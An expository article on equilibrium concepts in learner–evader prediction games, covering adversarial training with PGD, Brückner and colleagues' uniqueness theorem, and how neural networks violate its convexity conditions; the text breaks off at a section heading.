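# Equilibrium concepts for learner–evader games with neural networks and non-convex losses

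## The game between a learner and an evader

A prediction game models the contest between a learner, who trains a classifier, and an evader, who wants it to err. The learner picks the classifier, for instance a spam filter or a malware detector, and the evader picks how to alter the emails or programs it will classify. Each player's loss depends on both choices. Most machine learning assumes that a classifier will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, but this assumption fails wherever people write the data with the classifier in mind.

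Spam filtering is an early example. Simple statistical filters worked well until senders learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When the filters caught up, the senders found new tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this contest as a formal game. The learner loses utility for each feature of a message it measures and each mistake it makes. The evader gains utility when a malicious message gets through but loses some for each feature it changes, since a heavily disguised email may no longer sell the product. It therefore leaves a message unchanged when the changes needed to get it through would lose more utility than they would gain.

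*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) uses "prediction game" to mean a game in which each player's cost function depends on both players' actions. The learner is an email provider, and the evader is a single player representing all senders, who transforms the training data into future data.

### Payoff, perturbation set and robust loss

Let $x$ be an input, represented as a list of numbers such as pixel values or yes/no features of a program, and let $y$ be its correct label. The learner controls the classifier's parameters $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on that input. A loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise is flat almost everywhere, so its slope can't guide training. Learners therefore usually minimize a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which rises smoothly as the classifier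 gives less probability to the correct label.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, which take weighted sums of the numbers they receive and apply a simple non-linear function to them. Its loss is generally non-convex in the weights, meaning that the loss midway between two settings of the weights can exceed the average of the losses at both. For example, swapping two units within a layer leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical and usually raises the loss.

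The perturbation set $S$ contains the alterations that the evader may make. For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lets the evader change each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Malware is harder to handle because the altered program still has to run. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which search for a list of features that the detector would pass, from problem-space attacks, which build an actual program. An evader who finds such a list may still have no program that produces it, because the mapping from programs to features cannot in general be inverted.

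For a sample of $n$ inputs, the evader picks one alteration $\delta_i$ from $S$ for each input. Writing $\delta$ for the whole collection, the payoff is

$$f(\theta, \delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The learner wants $f$ to be small and the evader wants it to be large. For fixed $\theta$ the evader faces the inner maximization, the search for the worst permitted alteration of each input. Replacing every input by its worst alteration gives the robust loss:

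$$\rho(\theta) = \max_{\delta} f(\theta, \delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Mądry and colleagues define $\rho$ as an average over the whole data distribution, and this sum is its sample version. A low $\rho$ is useful because it amounts to a guarantee. If the worst permitted alterations do little damage, so do all the others, including those from attacks that nobody has yet invented.

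### A game with two features

Suppose every malicious program has two telltale features, a and b. The learner can check only one of them and flags a program if that feature is present. The evader can remove one feature without breaking the program, and it escapes detection if it removes the one the learner checks. The table gives the learner's loss, which is also the evader's gain.

| | Evader removes a | Evader removes b |
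|---|---|---|
| **Learner checks a** | 1 (escapes) | 0 (caught) |
| **Learner checks b** | 0 (caught) | 1 (escapes) |

The limited budget is essential, since a learner who checked both features would catch every program.

A game is zero-sum when one player gains exactly what the other loses, as in this table, and general-sum when the payoffs need not cancel. A pure strategy is a single definite choice, such as "check a". A best response is a player's best choice given a fixed choice by the other player. If the learner checks a, the evader's best response is to remove a. The learner's best response is then to check b, the evader's is to remove b, and the learner's is to check a again.

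A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In the zero-sum game above, it is a pair $(\theta^*, \delta^*)$ such that, for every $\theta$ and every $\delta$,

$$f(\theta^*, \delta) \le f(\theta^*, \delta^*) \le f(\theta, \delta^*).$$

The left inequality means that the evader cannot gain by changing its attack alone, and the right one means that the learner cannot gain by changing its classifier alone. None of the four cells in the table satisfies both inequalities, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Where the program escapes, the learner would gain by checking the other feature, and where it is caught, the evader would gain by removing the other feature.

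It does have one in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure ones. Let the learner check a with probability $p$ and the evader remove a with probability $q$, independently of each other. The escape rate is then

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The escape rate is 1/2 whatever the evader does if $p = 1/2$, and whatever the learner does if $q = 1/2$. Neither player can gain by moving away from $p = q = 1/2$ alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because if the learner checked a more than half the time, the evader would always remove a, and the learner would then want to switch to b.

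Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The theorem does not cover a learner whose parameters vary continuously. Even where it applies, the equilibrium can be impractical to compute. With $n$ yes/no features there are $2^n$ possible inputs and $2^{2^n}$ ways to label them, so Dalvi and colleagues expected the computation to be intractable in general.

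Randomness can help a learner in the same way when inputs are continuous. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with data on a line. Half of the data are labelled −1 and lie at 0, and the other half are labelled +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The evader may move each point by at most 1. One classifier labels as positive only the points to the left of −1/2, and another only those to the right of 1/2. The evader can make either classifier err on every input. A learner who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin errs on three quarters of the inputs on average, because pushing a point at 0 to the left or right fools only one of the two classifiers.

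*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) applies the idea to network training. The learner looks for a distribution over parameters, and the evader looks for a distribution over the allowed changes to each input.

### Who moves first

A Nash equilibrium fits a game in which neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. Often, though, the evader can study the finished classifier before it acts. When the learner commits first and the evader responds, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the learner then minimizes the robust loss $\rho$. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call the result a global minimax point. They count training against attacks as a sequential game, since the learner picks a classifier and the evader then looks for the alterations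 that hurt it most.

In the two-feature game, a learner who must commit openly to one rule is always evaded. A learner who moved second, knowing which feature was gone, would never be. The difference between the two losses is the duality gap:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta f(\theta, \delta) - \max_\delta \min_\theta f(\theta, \delta) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

The gap is never negative, because a learner who has seen the evader's move can do at least as well as one who has not. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, warn that the value of the game between classifiers and attacks can depend on who moves first. The gap in the two-feature game closes with mixed strategies, because the escape rate is 1/2 whichever player announces its probabilities first.

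For this to work, the learner must keep its coin tosses private. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomizing over which pure strategy to commit to. A learner who publishes the odds but tosses a new coin for every program holds the escape rate at 1/2, but if it tosses the coin once and ships the resulting detector, it has revealed a pure strategy, and an evader who inspects the detector escapes every time. Shipping a single trained network with fixed weights reveals a pure strategy in the same way. How much the evader sees varies, and Brückner and colleagues regard full knowledge of the model as a pessimistic assumption for email and credit-card fraud, where companies do not publish their defences in full.

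In finite zero-sum games the learner's optimal mixed commitment is also its Nash strategy, as Conitzer explains. In general-sum games the two can differ. Suppose that an escape is still worth 1 to the evader, but that removing feature a lowers its payoff by 0.2 because a is useful to the program. Removing b doesn't lower its payoff, and the learner still cares only about escapes. In the Nash equilibrium the learner checks a with probability 0.6, which gives the evader an expected payoff of 0.4 from either removal. The evader removes each feature half the time, and the escape rate stays at 1/2. If the learner instead announces in advance that it will check a with probability 0.59, the evader strictly prefers to remove b and escapes only 41% of the time. The learner gains from moving first because the evader also responds to its own loss from removing a, not only to the learner's harm.

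Multiple equilibria are also a bigger problem in general-sum games than in zero-sum games. Nash observed that in a two-person zero-sum game, the players can each take their strategy from a different equilibrium and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues point out that in their game such a mismatch may give both players arbitrarily large losses, so they think it is rational to expect equilibrium play only if the equilibrium is unique.

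### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Adversarial training is the usual way to train a neural network for this game. The learner repeatedly attacks its own current model and updates the parameters on the attacked inputs. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. In the version of Mądry and colleagues the loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training inputs with their labels.
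2. For each input $x$, choose a random starting point $x^0$ within the permitted alterations of $x$.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps: move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then return to the nearest permitted point. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for that return, $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the attacked inputs, take one step down it, and go back to step 1.

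Steps 2 and 3 approximate the evader's best response, while step 4 moves the learner only a short way towards its own best response. The justification for step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, whose conditions ordinary networks do not strictly meet.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 and limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. A one-step attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, an adversarially trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

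These accuracies are upper bounds on the true robustness, because PGD may stop at a local maximum and miss an alteration with higher loss elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but with very similar losses. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with higher loss could still exist, but conjecture that an attack using only gradients would not find alterations with much higher loss.

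The loop requires attacking the current model, which can take a lot of computation for malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt as malware changes over time, and hardens them in two ways. One defence computes new PGD perturbations of the features for every batch. The other trains on real programs altered by the MalGuise attack, which have to be produced in advance against the undefended detector. With MalGuise, the evader's move stays fixed while the learner adjusts to it, so the learner moves second during training, but the evader can move again after release.

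Dalvi and colleagues left open whether equilibria exist in general. They instead studied an exchange in which the evader attacks an unsuspecting filter and the learner then builds the best filter against that attack. In the two-feature game, such an exchange would never end, because each best response to a pure strategy gives the other player a reason to switch. Brückner and colleagues proved that a unique equilibrium exists under certain convexity conditions, but neural networks and yes/no features violate those conditions. When the classical equilibrium is unavailable, what should count as a solution, and does adversarial training find it?

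## The convex equilibrium theorem and where neural networks break it

Brückner and colleagues expect players to play an equilibrium only if it is unique, so they look for conditions that guarantee uniqueness. They also assume that the players move simultaneously, know each other's cost functions and available actions, and minimize their own costs. Whether the players move simultaneously and know each other's costs depends on the application, but we can prove mathematically whether a given game has a unique equilibrium.

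A game with one legitimate email shows why uniqueness matters. The sender picks a number $z$ that marks the message, and the learner picks a weight $w$ for that mark. The filter tends to block the message when $wz$ is positive, and both players want it to get through. Each player's loss is $\log(1+e^{wz})$ plus a small penalty for large values, $0.05w^2$ for the learner and $0.05z^2$ for the sender. One equilibrium is $w=z=0$, where each player's loss is 0.69. Two better ones lie near $(1.48, -1.48)$ and $(-1.48, 1.48)$, where each player's loss is 0.22. But if the learner takes $w=1.48$ from one of these and the sender takes $z=1.48$ from the other, each player's loss is 2.41. The loss from this mismatch grows without limit as the penalties shrink to zero.

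### The conditions for existence and uniqueness

The learner of Brückner and colleagues uses a linear score. Each input $x_i$ is a vector of features, and the evader replaces it with another vector $z_i$. The learner flags the input as malicious if $w^\top z_i$ is positive. Malicious inputs have the label $y_i=+1$ and legitimate ones $y_i=-1$. The learner's cost $C_L$ and the evader's cost $C_E$ are

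$$C_L(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\ell_L(w^\top z_i,y_i)+\lambda_L\Omega_L(w),$$

$$C_E(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^n d_i\,\ell_E(w^\top z_i,y_i)+\lambda_E\Omega_E(z).$$

The positive factors $c_i$ and $d_i$ set how much each example matters to each player, and each set of factors sums to 1. The regularizer $\Omega_L$ penalizes large weights, while $\Omega_E$ penalizes large changes to the original data. The strengths $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_E$ scale these penalties.

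To guarantee that an equilibrium exists, Brückner and colleagues assume the following:

- Both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score.
- Both regularizers are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic function.
- Both strategy sets are non-empty, compact and convex subsets of finite-dimensional spaces. A compact set is closed and bounded, and a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

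Under these assumptions, each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own choice. Each player therefore has exactly one best response to any choice by the other, and this response varies continuously with that choice. The map from a pair of choices to the pair of best responses is then a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has at least one fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium. This argument depends on the score being linear, because a convex loss of $w^\top z_i$ is then convex in $w$ for fixed $z_i$ and in $z_i$ for fixed $w$.

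The marker game satisfies all of these conditions and still has three equilibria. For uniqueness, Brückner and colleagues add three requirements. The two losses must have the same second derivative in the score, so that they curve equally. Either the two players must weight each example equally ($c_i=d_i$), or the evader's penalty for altering one example must not depend on how it alters the others. Finally, the regularization must be strong enough:

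$$\lambda_L\lambda_E>\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_i c_i d_i}{m_L m_E},\qquad \tau=\sup\tfrac12\left|\ell_L'+\ell_E'\right|.$$

Here $m_L$ and $m_E$ are the smallest eigenvalues of the two regularizers' Hessians. The supremum is over all possible scores and labels, and primes denote derivatives with respect to the score. If these conditions hold, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

### How the proof works

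The proof splits the evader into $n$ players, one for each example. This leaves the equilibria unchanged because the evader's cost is smooth and convex and the evader can alter each example independently. Let $u=(w,z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the choices of all the players. The proof takes the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice, multiplies the gradient for example $i$ by $c_i/d_i$, and stacks all the gradients into one vector $g(u)$.

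Rosen showed in 1965 that a game has at most one equilibrium if $g$ is strictly monotone, meaning that for any two different points $u$ and $v$,

$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^\top(u-v)>0.$$

Suppose there were two equilibria, $u$ and $v$. At $u$ no player could lower its cost by moving towards $v$, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge 0$. Likewise, $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(u)-g(v))^\top(u-v)\le 0$, which contradicts monotonicity.

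Brückner and colleagues check this condition using the pseudo-Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The condition holds if $J$ is positive definite everywhere, meaning $q^\top Jq>0$ for every non-zero vector $q$. They write $J$ as a sum $J_1+J_2+J_3$ and examine each matrix separately. Let $q=(a,b_1,\dots,b_n)$, where $a$ is a change in the learner's weights and $b_i$ is a change in example $i$.

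$J_1$ collects the second derivatives of the losses. Because the two losses curve equally, its terms combine into squares:

$$q^\top J_1q=\sum_i c_i\,\ell''_i\,(a^\top z_i+b_i^\top w)^2\ \ge 0.$$

$J_2$ contains the first derivatives of the losses and the guaranteed minimum curvature of the regularizers:

$$q^\top J_2q=\lambda_Lm_L\|a\|^2+\sum_i\frac{c_i}{d_i}\lambda_Em_E\|b_i\|^2+\sum_i c_i(\ell'_{L,i}+\ell'_{E,i})\,a^\top b_i.$$

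The last sum, which can be negative, arises because the score multiplies the learner's choice by the evader's, so a change by one player alters the slope that the other faces. Completing the square in each $b_i$ shows that the regularizers outweigh this sum exactly when the condition on $\lambda_L\lambda_E$ holds for the worst possible slopes. $J_3$ contains the regularizers' curvature beyond their minimum, which cannot be negative. The requirement about example weights keeps it nonnegative after multiplication by $c_i/d_i$. The sum of the three matrices is therefore positive definite.

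Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already claimed a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The earlier argument split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices and showed that all their eigenvalues had positive real parts. This property does not survive addition. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

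Both matrices have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 5 and −1. A non-symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues also need not be positive definite. For example, $q^\top Aq=-1$ when $q=(1,-1)$. The 2012 proof avoids both problems by working with positive definiteness throughout.

### How much regularization is enough

The condition becomes simple in a standard case. Let both players use logistic losses and weight every example by $1/n$. Let the learner's regularizer be $\frac12\|w\|^2$ and the evader's be the average of $\frac12\|z_i-x_i\|^2$ over the examples. Then $m_L=1$, $m_E=1/n$ and $\sum_i c_id_i=1/n$. The sample size cancels, leaving

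$$\lambda_L\lambda_E>\tau^2.$$

The value of $\tau$ depends on the evader's loss. The learner's logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ for a score $s$. If the evader's loss is its mirror image, $\log(1+e^{ys})$, the slopes of the two losses partly cancel, and their sum lies between −1 and 1. So $\tau<1/2$, and $\lambda_L\lambda_E \ge 1/4$ guarantees a unique equilibrium.

Brückner and colleagues mention such mirrored losses, but the logistic game they analyse in detail has a different evader. This evader represents all senders, including honest ones, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{s})$, which increases with the score $s$ whatever the label. On legitimate mail the two players have the same loss, and the slopes of their losses can add up to almost 2. This raises the bound on $\tau$ from $1/2$ to 1, so the guarantee requires a product of at least 1.

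Shared interests therefore make uniqueness harder to guarantee, as the marker game illustrates. Its two strengths are both 0.1, so their product is 0.01. Solving for its equilibria shows that the two extra ones exist exactly when the product is below $1/4$. When the product is between $1/4$ and 1, the equilibrium is unique, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

Brückner and colleagues also tested what happens when the condition fails. They drew 400 emails at random, ran two different algorithms from random starting points, and repeated this ten times for each setting. Both algorithms reached the same equilibrium, to within numerical accuracy, when the condition held and also when the product was up to four times too small. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The agreement at milder violations does not prove that the equilibrium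 is unique, because the searches could have missed others.

The equilibrium filter performs worse than an ordinary one if the evader does nothing. On mail from an email provider, an ordinary logistic filter had an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.957 on unaltered messages and 0.912 after the evader applied its equilibrium alterations. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925. Brückner and colleagues call this test semi-artificial because they cannot know whether real spammers play an equilibrium.

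### An evader who maximizes the learner's loss

The evader in this theorem minimizes a convex loss of its own. In the zero-sum game of adversarial training, it instead maximizes the learner's loss, and the theorem's conditions fail even for a linear classifier. Maximizing a convex loss is the same as minimizing a concave one, so the evader's loss is no longer convex. The equal-curvature requirement also fails unless the loss is linear in the score, because when $\ell_E=-\ell_L$ the second derivatives have opposite signs and can be equal only if both are zero.

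A penalty on distance can make the evader's objective concave again. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is at most $1/4$, so its curvature in the input is at most $\|w\|^2/4$. If the evader subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-x\|^2$ from its gain, its objective is therefore concave when $\lambda\ge\|w\|^2/4$. A hard limit on the alteration doesn't change the objective's curvature, so it doesn't restore concavity.

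For linear classifiers, this failure is harmless. The evader's best move is to push the score as far as possible in the wrong direction. If it may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, it does this with $\delta=-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$. A pure equilibrium exists whenever the robust loss has a minimizer $w^*$ and the perturbation set is compact and convex. All the worst alterations of an example give it the same score, and they form a convex set. At $w^*$, the evader can therefore choose among them so that the slope of the learner's loss in $w$ is zero. Since the loss is convex in $w$, the learner cannot improve on $w^*$ against those alterations. An equilibrium therefore exists even though the evader's problem is non-concave and the theorem's proof does not apply, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

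### What fails for a neural network

Networks can violate every one of the main conditions, but the violations differ in how much damage they do.

| Condition | How a network violates it | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cost convex in the weights | The average of two good settings can be bad | Existence |
| Evader's cost convex in the input | The score is a non-linear function of the input | Existence |
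| Compact strategy sets | Weights can grow without limit | Existence |
| Convex set of reachable features | Hidden layers map inputs onto curved sets | Existence |
| Strictly monotone gradients | Reordering hidden units gives further equilibria | Uniqueness |
| Twice differentiable costs | ReLU units have kinks | Only the proof |

**Convexity in the weights.** The smallest example of a non-convex loss comes from a network with one hidden unit and no non-linear function, which outputs $w_2w_1x$. If the target output at $x=1$ is 1, the squared loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give zero loss, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives a loss of 1, so the loss is not convex. A learner with such a loss may have several best responses, or a best response that jumps when the evader changes its attack, and the fixed-point argument then fails.

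Non-convexity can remove the equilibrium itself. Consider a detector made of two ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Its score is

$$1-\max(0,x-\theta)-\max(0,\theta-x)=1-|x-\theta|.$$

The score peaks at $\theta$, which the learner chooses from $[-1, 1]$. The evader chooses a single input from the same interval. Suppose the input is harmless and the evader wants the detector to flag it. The evader then moves the input to $\theta$, and the learner moves $\theta$ to the endpoint farther from the input, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. The evader's best response is unique and varies continuously with $\theta$, so the equilibrium fails to exist only because the learner's loss is non-convex.

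**Convexity in the input.** The same detector also has no pure equilibrium when the input is malicious. The learner now wants a high score, so it moves the peak to the input, while the evader moves to the endpoint farther from the peak. This time the learner's logistic loss is convex in $\theta$, but the evader's best response jumps from one end of the interval to the other as the peak crosses zero. Non-convexity in either player's problem can therefore be enough to rule out a pure equilibrium.

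**Compactness.** Even a linear classifier may have no best response if its weights are unbounded. Logistic loss on a single positive example at $x=1$ is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. The same happens whenever a classifier separates all the examples, because scaling up its weights lowers the loss further. An equilibrium requires a best response, so a game in which the learner never has one has no equilibrium.

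This failure is easy to repair, because limiting the weights to a closed ball or penalizing their squared size restores a minimizer. Brückner and colleagues restrict both players to balls in their experiments and note that a very large radius makes the limit irrelevant in practice. But compactness restores only the best responses. It does not help in the ReLU detector game, where both players already have compact strategy sets.

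**Convexity of the reachable features.** Treating a network's hidden layers as a fixed feature map and its last layer as a linear classifier makes the learner's problem convex. But the evader can reach only features that some input produces, and these may not form a convex set. For example, the features $(x,x^2)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 trace an arc of a parabola. The midpoint between the features of −1 and 1 is $(0,1)$, which no input produces.

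Suppose the score is $1+ax-x^2$, the input is malicious, and the learner picks $a$ between −1 and 1. If $a$ is positive, the evader moves to $x=-1$, and the learner then wants a negative $a$. If $a$ is negative, the same happens with the signs reversed. At $a=0$ the evader is indifferent between the two ends, but either choice gives the learner a reason to change $a$, so there is again no pure equilibrium. If the evader could use the missing point $(0,1)$, that point and $a=0$ would form an equilibrium. Filling in the evader's strategy set therefore creates an equilibrium at a point the evader cannot play. Yes/no features cause the same problem. Brückner and colleagues accept this relaxation and expect it to make the learner more defensive than necessary, though less so than a worst-case strategy.

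**Uniqueness.** Suppose an equilibrium exists and its network has $m$ hidden units with different weights in one layer. Reordering these units changes neither the outputs nor the squared penalty, so each of the $m!$ orderings is an equilibrium. The game therefore cannot be strictly monotone.

This kind of multiplicity does not harm the players. An attack that is a best response to one ordering is also a best response to the others, because they all compute the same function. The harmful mismatch in the marker game arises from equilibria with different functions, which a network may also have. Very strong regularization could remove all the extra solutions, but it would make the network useless. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss of the two-weight network leaves two minimizers of opposite sign when $\lambda<2$. For $\lambda\geq 2$, the only minimizer is $w_1=w_2=0$, which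 outputs zero for every input.

**Smoothness.** ReLU units have no derivative at zero, so the pseudo-Jacobian does not exist everywhere. The proof needs these derivatives, but the result does not. The fixed-point argument for existence requires continuous costs, not second derivatives, and one can check Rosen's condition without differentiating $g$. Brückner and colleagues had the same problem with the hinge loss of support vector machines, which has a kink, and replaced it with a smooth loss of similar shape. In a network, one can likewise replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus. Smoothing the detector above would not create a pure equilibrium, because both players would still want to move as before.

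### Can convexity be recovered?

Whether a loss is convex in the weights depends on how the classifier is parameterized. The two-weight network's loss, for example, is non-convex in $(w_1,w_2)$ but convex in the network's output. Researchers have tried several ways to use this kind of structure.

Kernel methods avoid hidden weights. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, so a classifier can be linear in the features but highly non-linear in the input. Brückner and colleagues extend their theorem to kernels by assuming that the weights and all altered examples are linear combinations of the training examples' feature vectors, and that the strategy sets can be restated in terms of the coefficients of these combinations.

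This keeps the learner's problem convex but enlarges the evader's strategy set. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)=1$, so every input has a feature vector of length 1. The midpoint between two different feature vectors is shorter than 1, so no input can produce it. The equilibrium may therefore involve alterations that exist only in feature space. To carry one out, the evader must look for an input with matching features. Brückner and colleagues point to existing search methods, one of which solves a non-convex problem.

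Very wide networks offer another route. As the width of a suitably initialized network tends to infinity, training changes its weights so little that its output is almost linear in them, and the network behaves much like a kernel method. Proofs for finite networks require the corresponding kernel to be well-conditioned at the start and to stay nearly constant during training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) review this work in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* and note that it mostly concerns minimizing a loss. Work on adversarial training in wide networks is also about finding a minimizer of the robust loss rather than an equilibrium between two players. The evader's problem can also remain non-convex, because an output that is almost linear in the weights need not be linear in the input.

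#### Hidden convexity

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, study games of the form

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ L\big(F(\theta),G(\phi)\big).$$

The function $L$ is convex in the output of $F$ and concave in the output of $G$. The players control these outputs only through the parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$, and the maps $F$ and $G$ may be non-linear. The game can therefore be non-convex in its parameters even though it is convex-concave in the outputs. Its natural solutions are the parameters whose outputs form an equilibrium of the convex-concave game.

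Flokas and colleagues analyse gradient descent ascent (GDA), in which the learner steps down and the evader steps up the gradient of the shared payoff. They use its continuous-time version and prove convergence under four assumptions:

- The underlying game has an equilibrium.
- It is strictly convex for the minimizing player or strictly concave for the maximizing one.
- Separate groups of parameters control the separate coordinates of $F$ and $G$.
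- The starting point is "safe", meaning that the gradient path from it can reach the required outputs.

The two-weight network shows why the starting point matters. From $(1,-1)$, gradient descent moves both weights at the same rate towards $(0,0)$, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is still 1. The network therefore never reaches the required output of 1 from that start.

Without strictness, GDA can circle the solution forever, as it does when $L$ is bilinear (linear in each player's output separately). Flokas and colleagues show that a little regularization restores convergence, but to the solution of a slightly different game. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) extends the approach from continuous time to an algorithm with discrete steps.

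The assumption of separate parameters excludes ordinary networks, in which every output depends on many shared weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis drop it. In their main theorem each player trains its own network with one hidden layer, and the payoff is

$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G).$$

The terms $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex in the networks' outputs, and $I_2$ is bilinear. The learner and the evader take turns updating their weights by gradient steps. With high probability over the random starting weights, they converge exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis believe this is the first such result for games between two-layer networks.

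Their proof uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a player's gradient to be large whenever that player is far from its best response. In the two-weight network the squared length of the gradient is

$$4(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

So the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero or both weights are zero. More generally, the condition holds as long as changing the weights can move the output in every direction, at a rate that stays above some positive constant. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random initialization makes this true for wide enough networks. They then bound the total distance the weights travel, so training stays in the region where it holds. If both players satisfy the condition, every point with zero gradient is a Nash equilibrium.

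The result needs further assumptions. The networks' activation functions must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU, though Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect their analysis could cover it. The starting weights must be Gaussian with small enough variance, and the training data must be well spread. The width must grow roughly as $n^3/d$ for $n$ examples with $d$ input coordinates. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with $d=3072$, this comes to about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

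The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider this assumption mild, partly because the weights stay in a bounded region during training. But the ReLU detector shows that boundedness alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. Their result explains how training can find an equilibrium in a favourable game, but does not establish which games have one.

The result of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also does not cover adversarial training, the usual learner–evader game, in which the learner chooses a network's weights and the evader chooses inputs to that same network. It covers games in which both players choose weights or both choose inputs to fixed random networks. In adversarial training, one cannot in general separate the network's output into a function $F(\theta)$ of the weights and a function $G(\delta)$ of the input change, both of fixed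 size, that enter a convex-concave payoff. A linear score does separate in this way, which is why the theorem of Brückner and colleagues could use it.

#### Choosing functions and distributions

Another option is to build the required structure into the players' cost functions. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) fits games to data with neural networks whose form guarantees monotonicity for every parameter value. Part of the model is an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input. A setting $\mu$ controls how strongly monotone the game must be, and a larger value makes the game easier to solve but restricts which games the model can represent. This works when the goal is to learn the players' cost functions. In a prediction game, those functions follow from the classifier's errors, and an input-convex score would at most help with the evader's side.

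Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, keep ordinary networks but change what counts as a strategy. They regard unbounded weights as a minor problem but non-convexity in the weights as intrinsic to neural networks. Many payoffs are still convex-concave in the functions or probability distributions that the networks represent. However, the average of two functions computed by networks of a given size may require a larger network to compute.

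For networks whose last layer is linear, the larger network can be built by placing the two networks side by side and halving their output weights. In the two-weight example, averaging the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ gives a network that outputs zero, but combining the networks this way gives one with two hidden units that outputs $x$, as both original networks do. Gidel and colleagues first find an equilibrium among averages of many networks. They then show that averages of relatively few networks come close to it, and that one larger network can represent each such average. Their theorem therefore gives an approximate equilibrium between players of limited capacity. It requires a payoff that is bilinear in the functions or distributions, so it does not cover cross-entropy, which is curved in the classifier's output.

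In a prediction game, the learner would choose a function and the evader would choose a distribution over altered inputs. The expected loss is linear in that distribution however irregular the network is, so letting the evader randomize makes its side of the game well-behaved. The ReLU detector with a malicious input then has an equilibrium in which the evader picks −1 or 1 with equal probability and the learner sets $\theta=0$.

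## Equilibria in randomized classifiers and attacks

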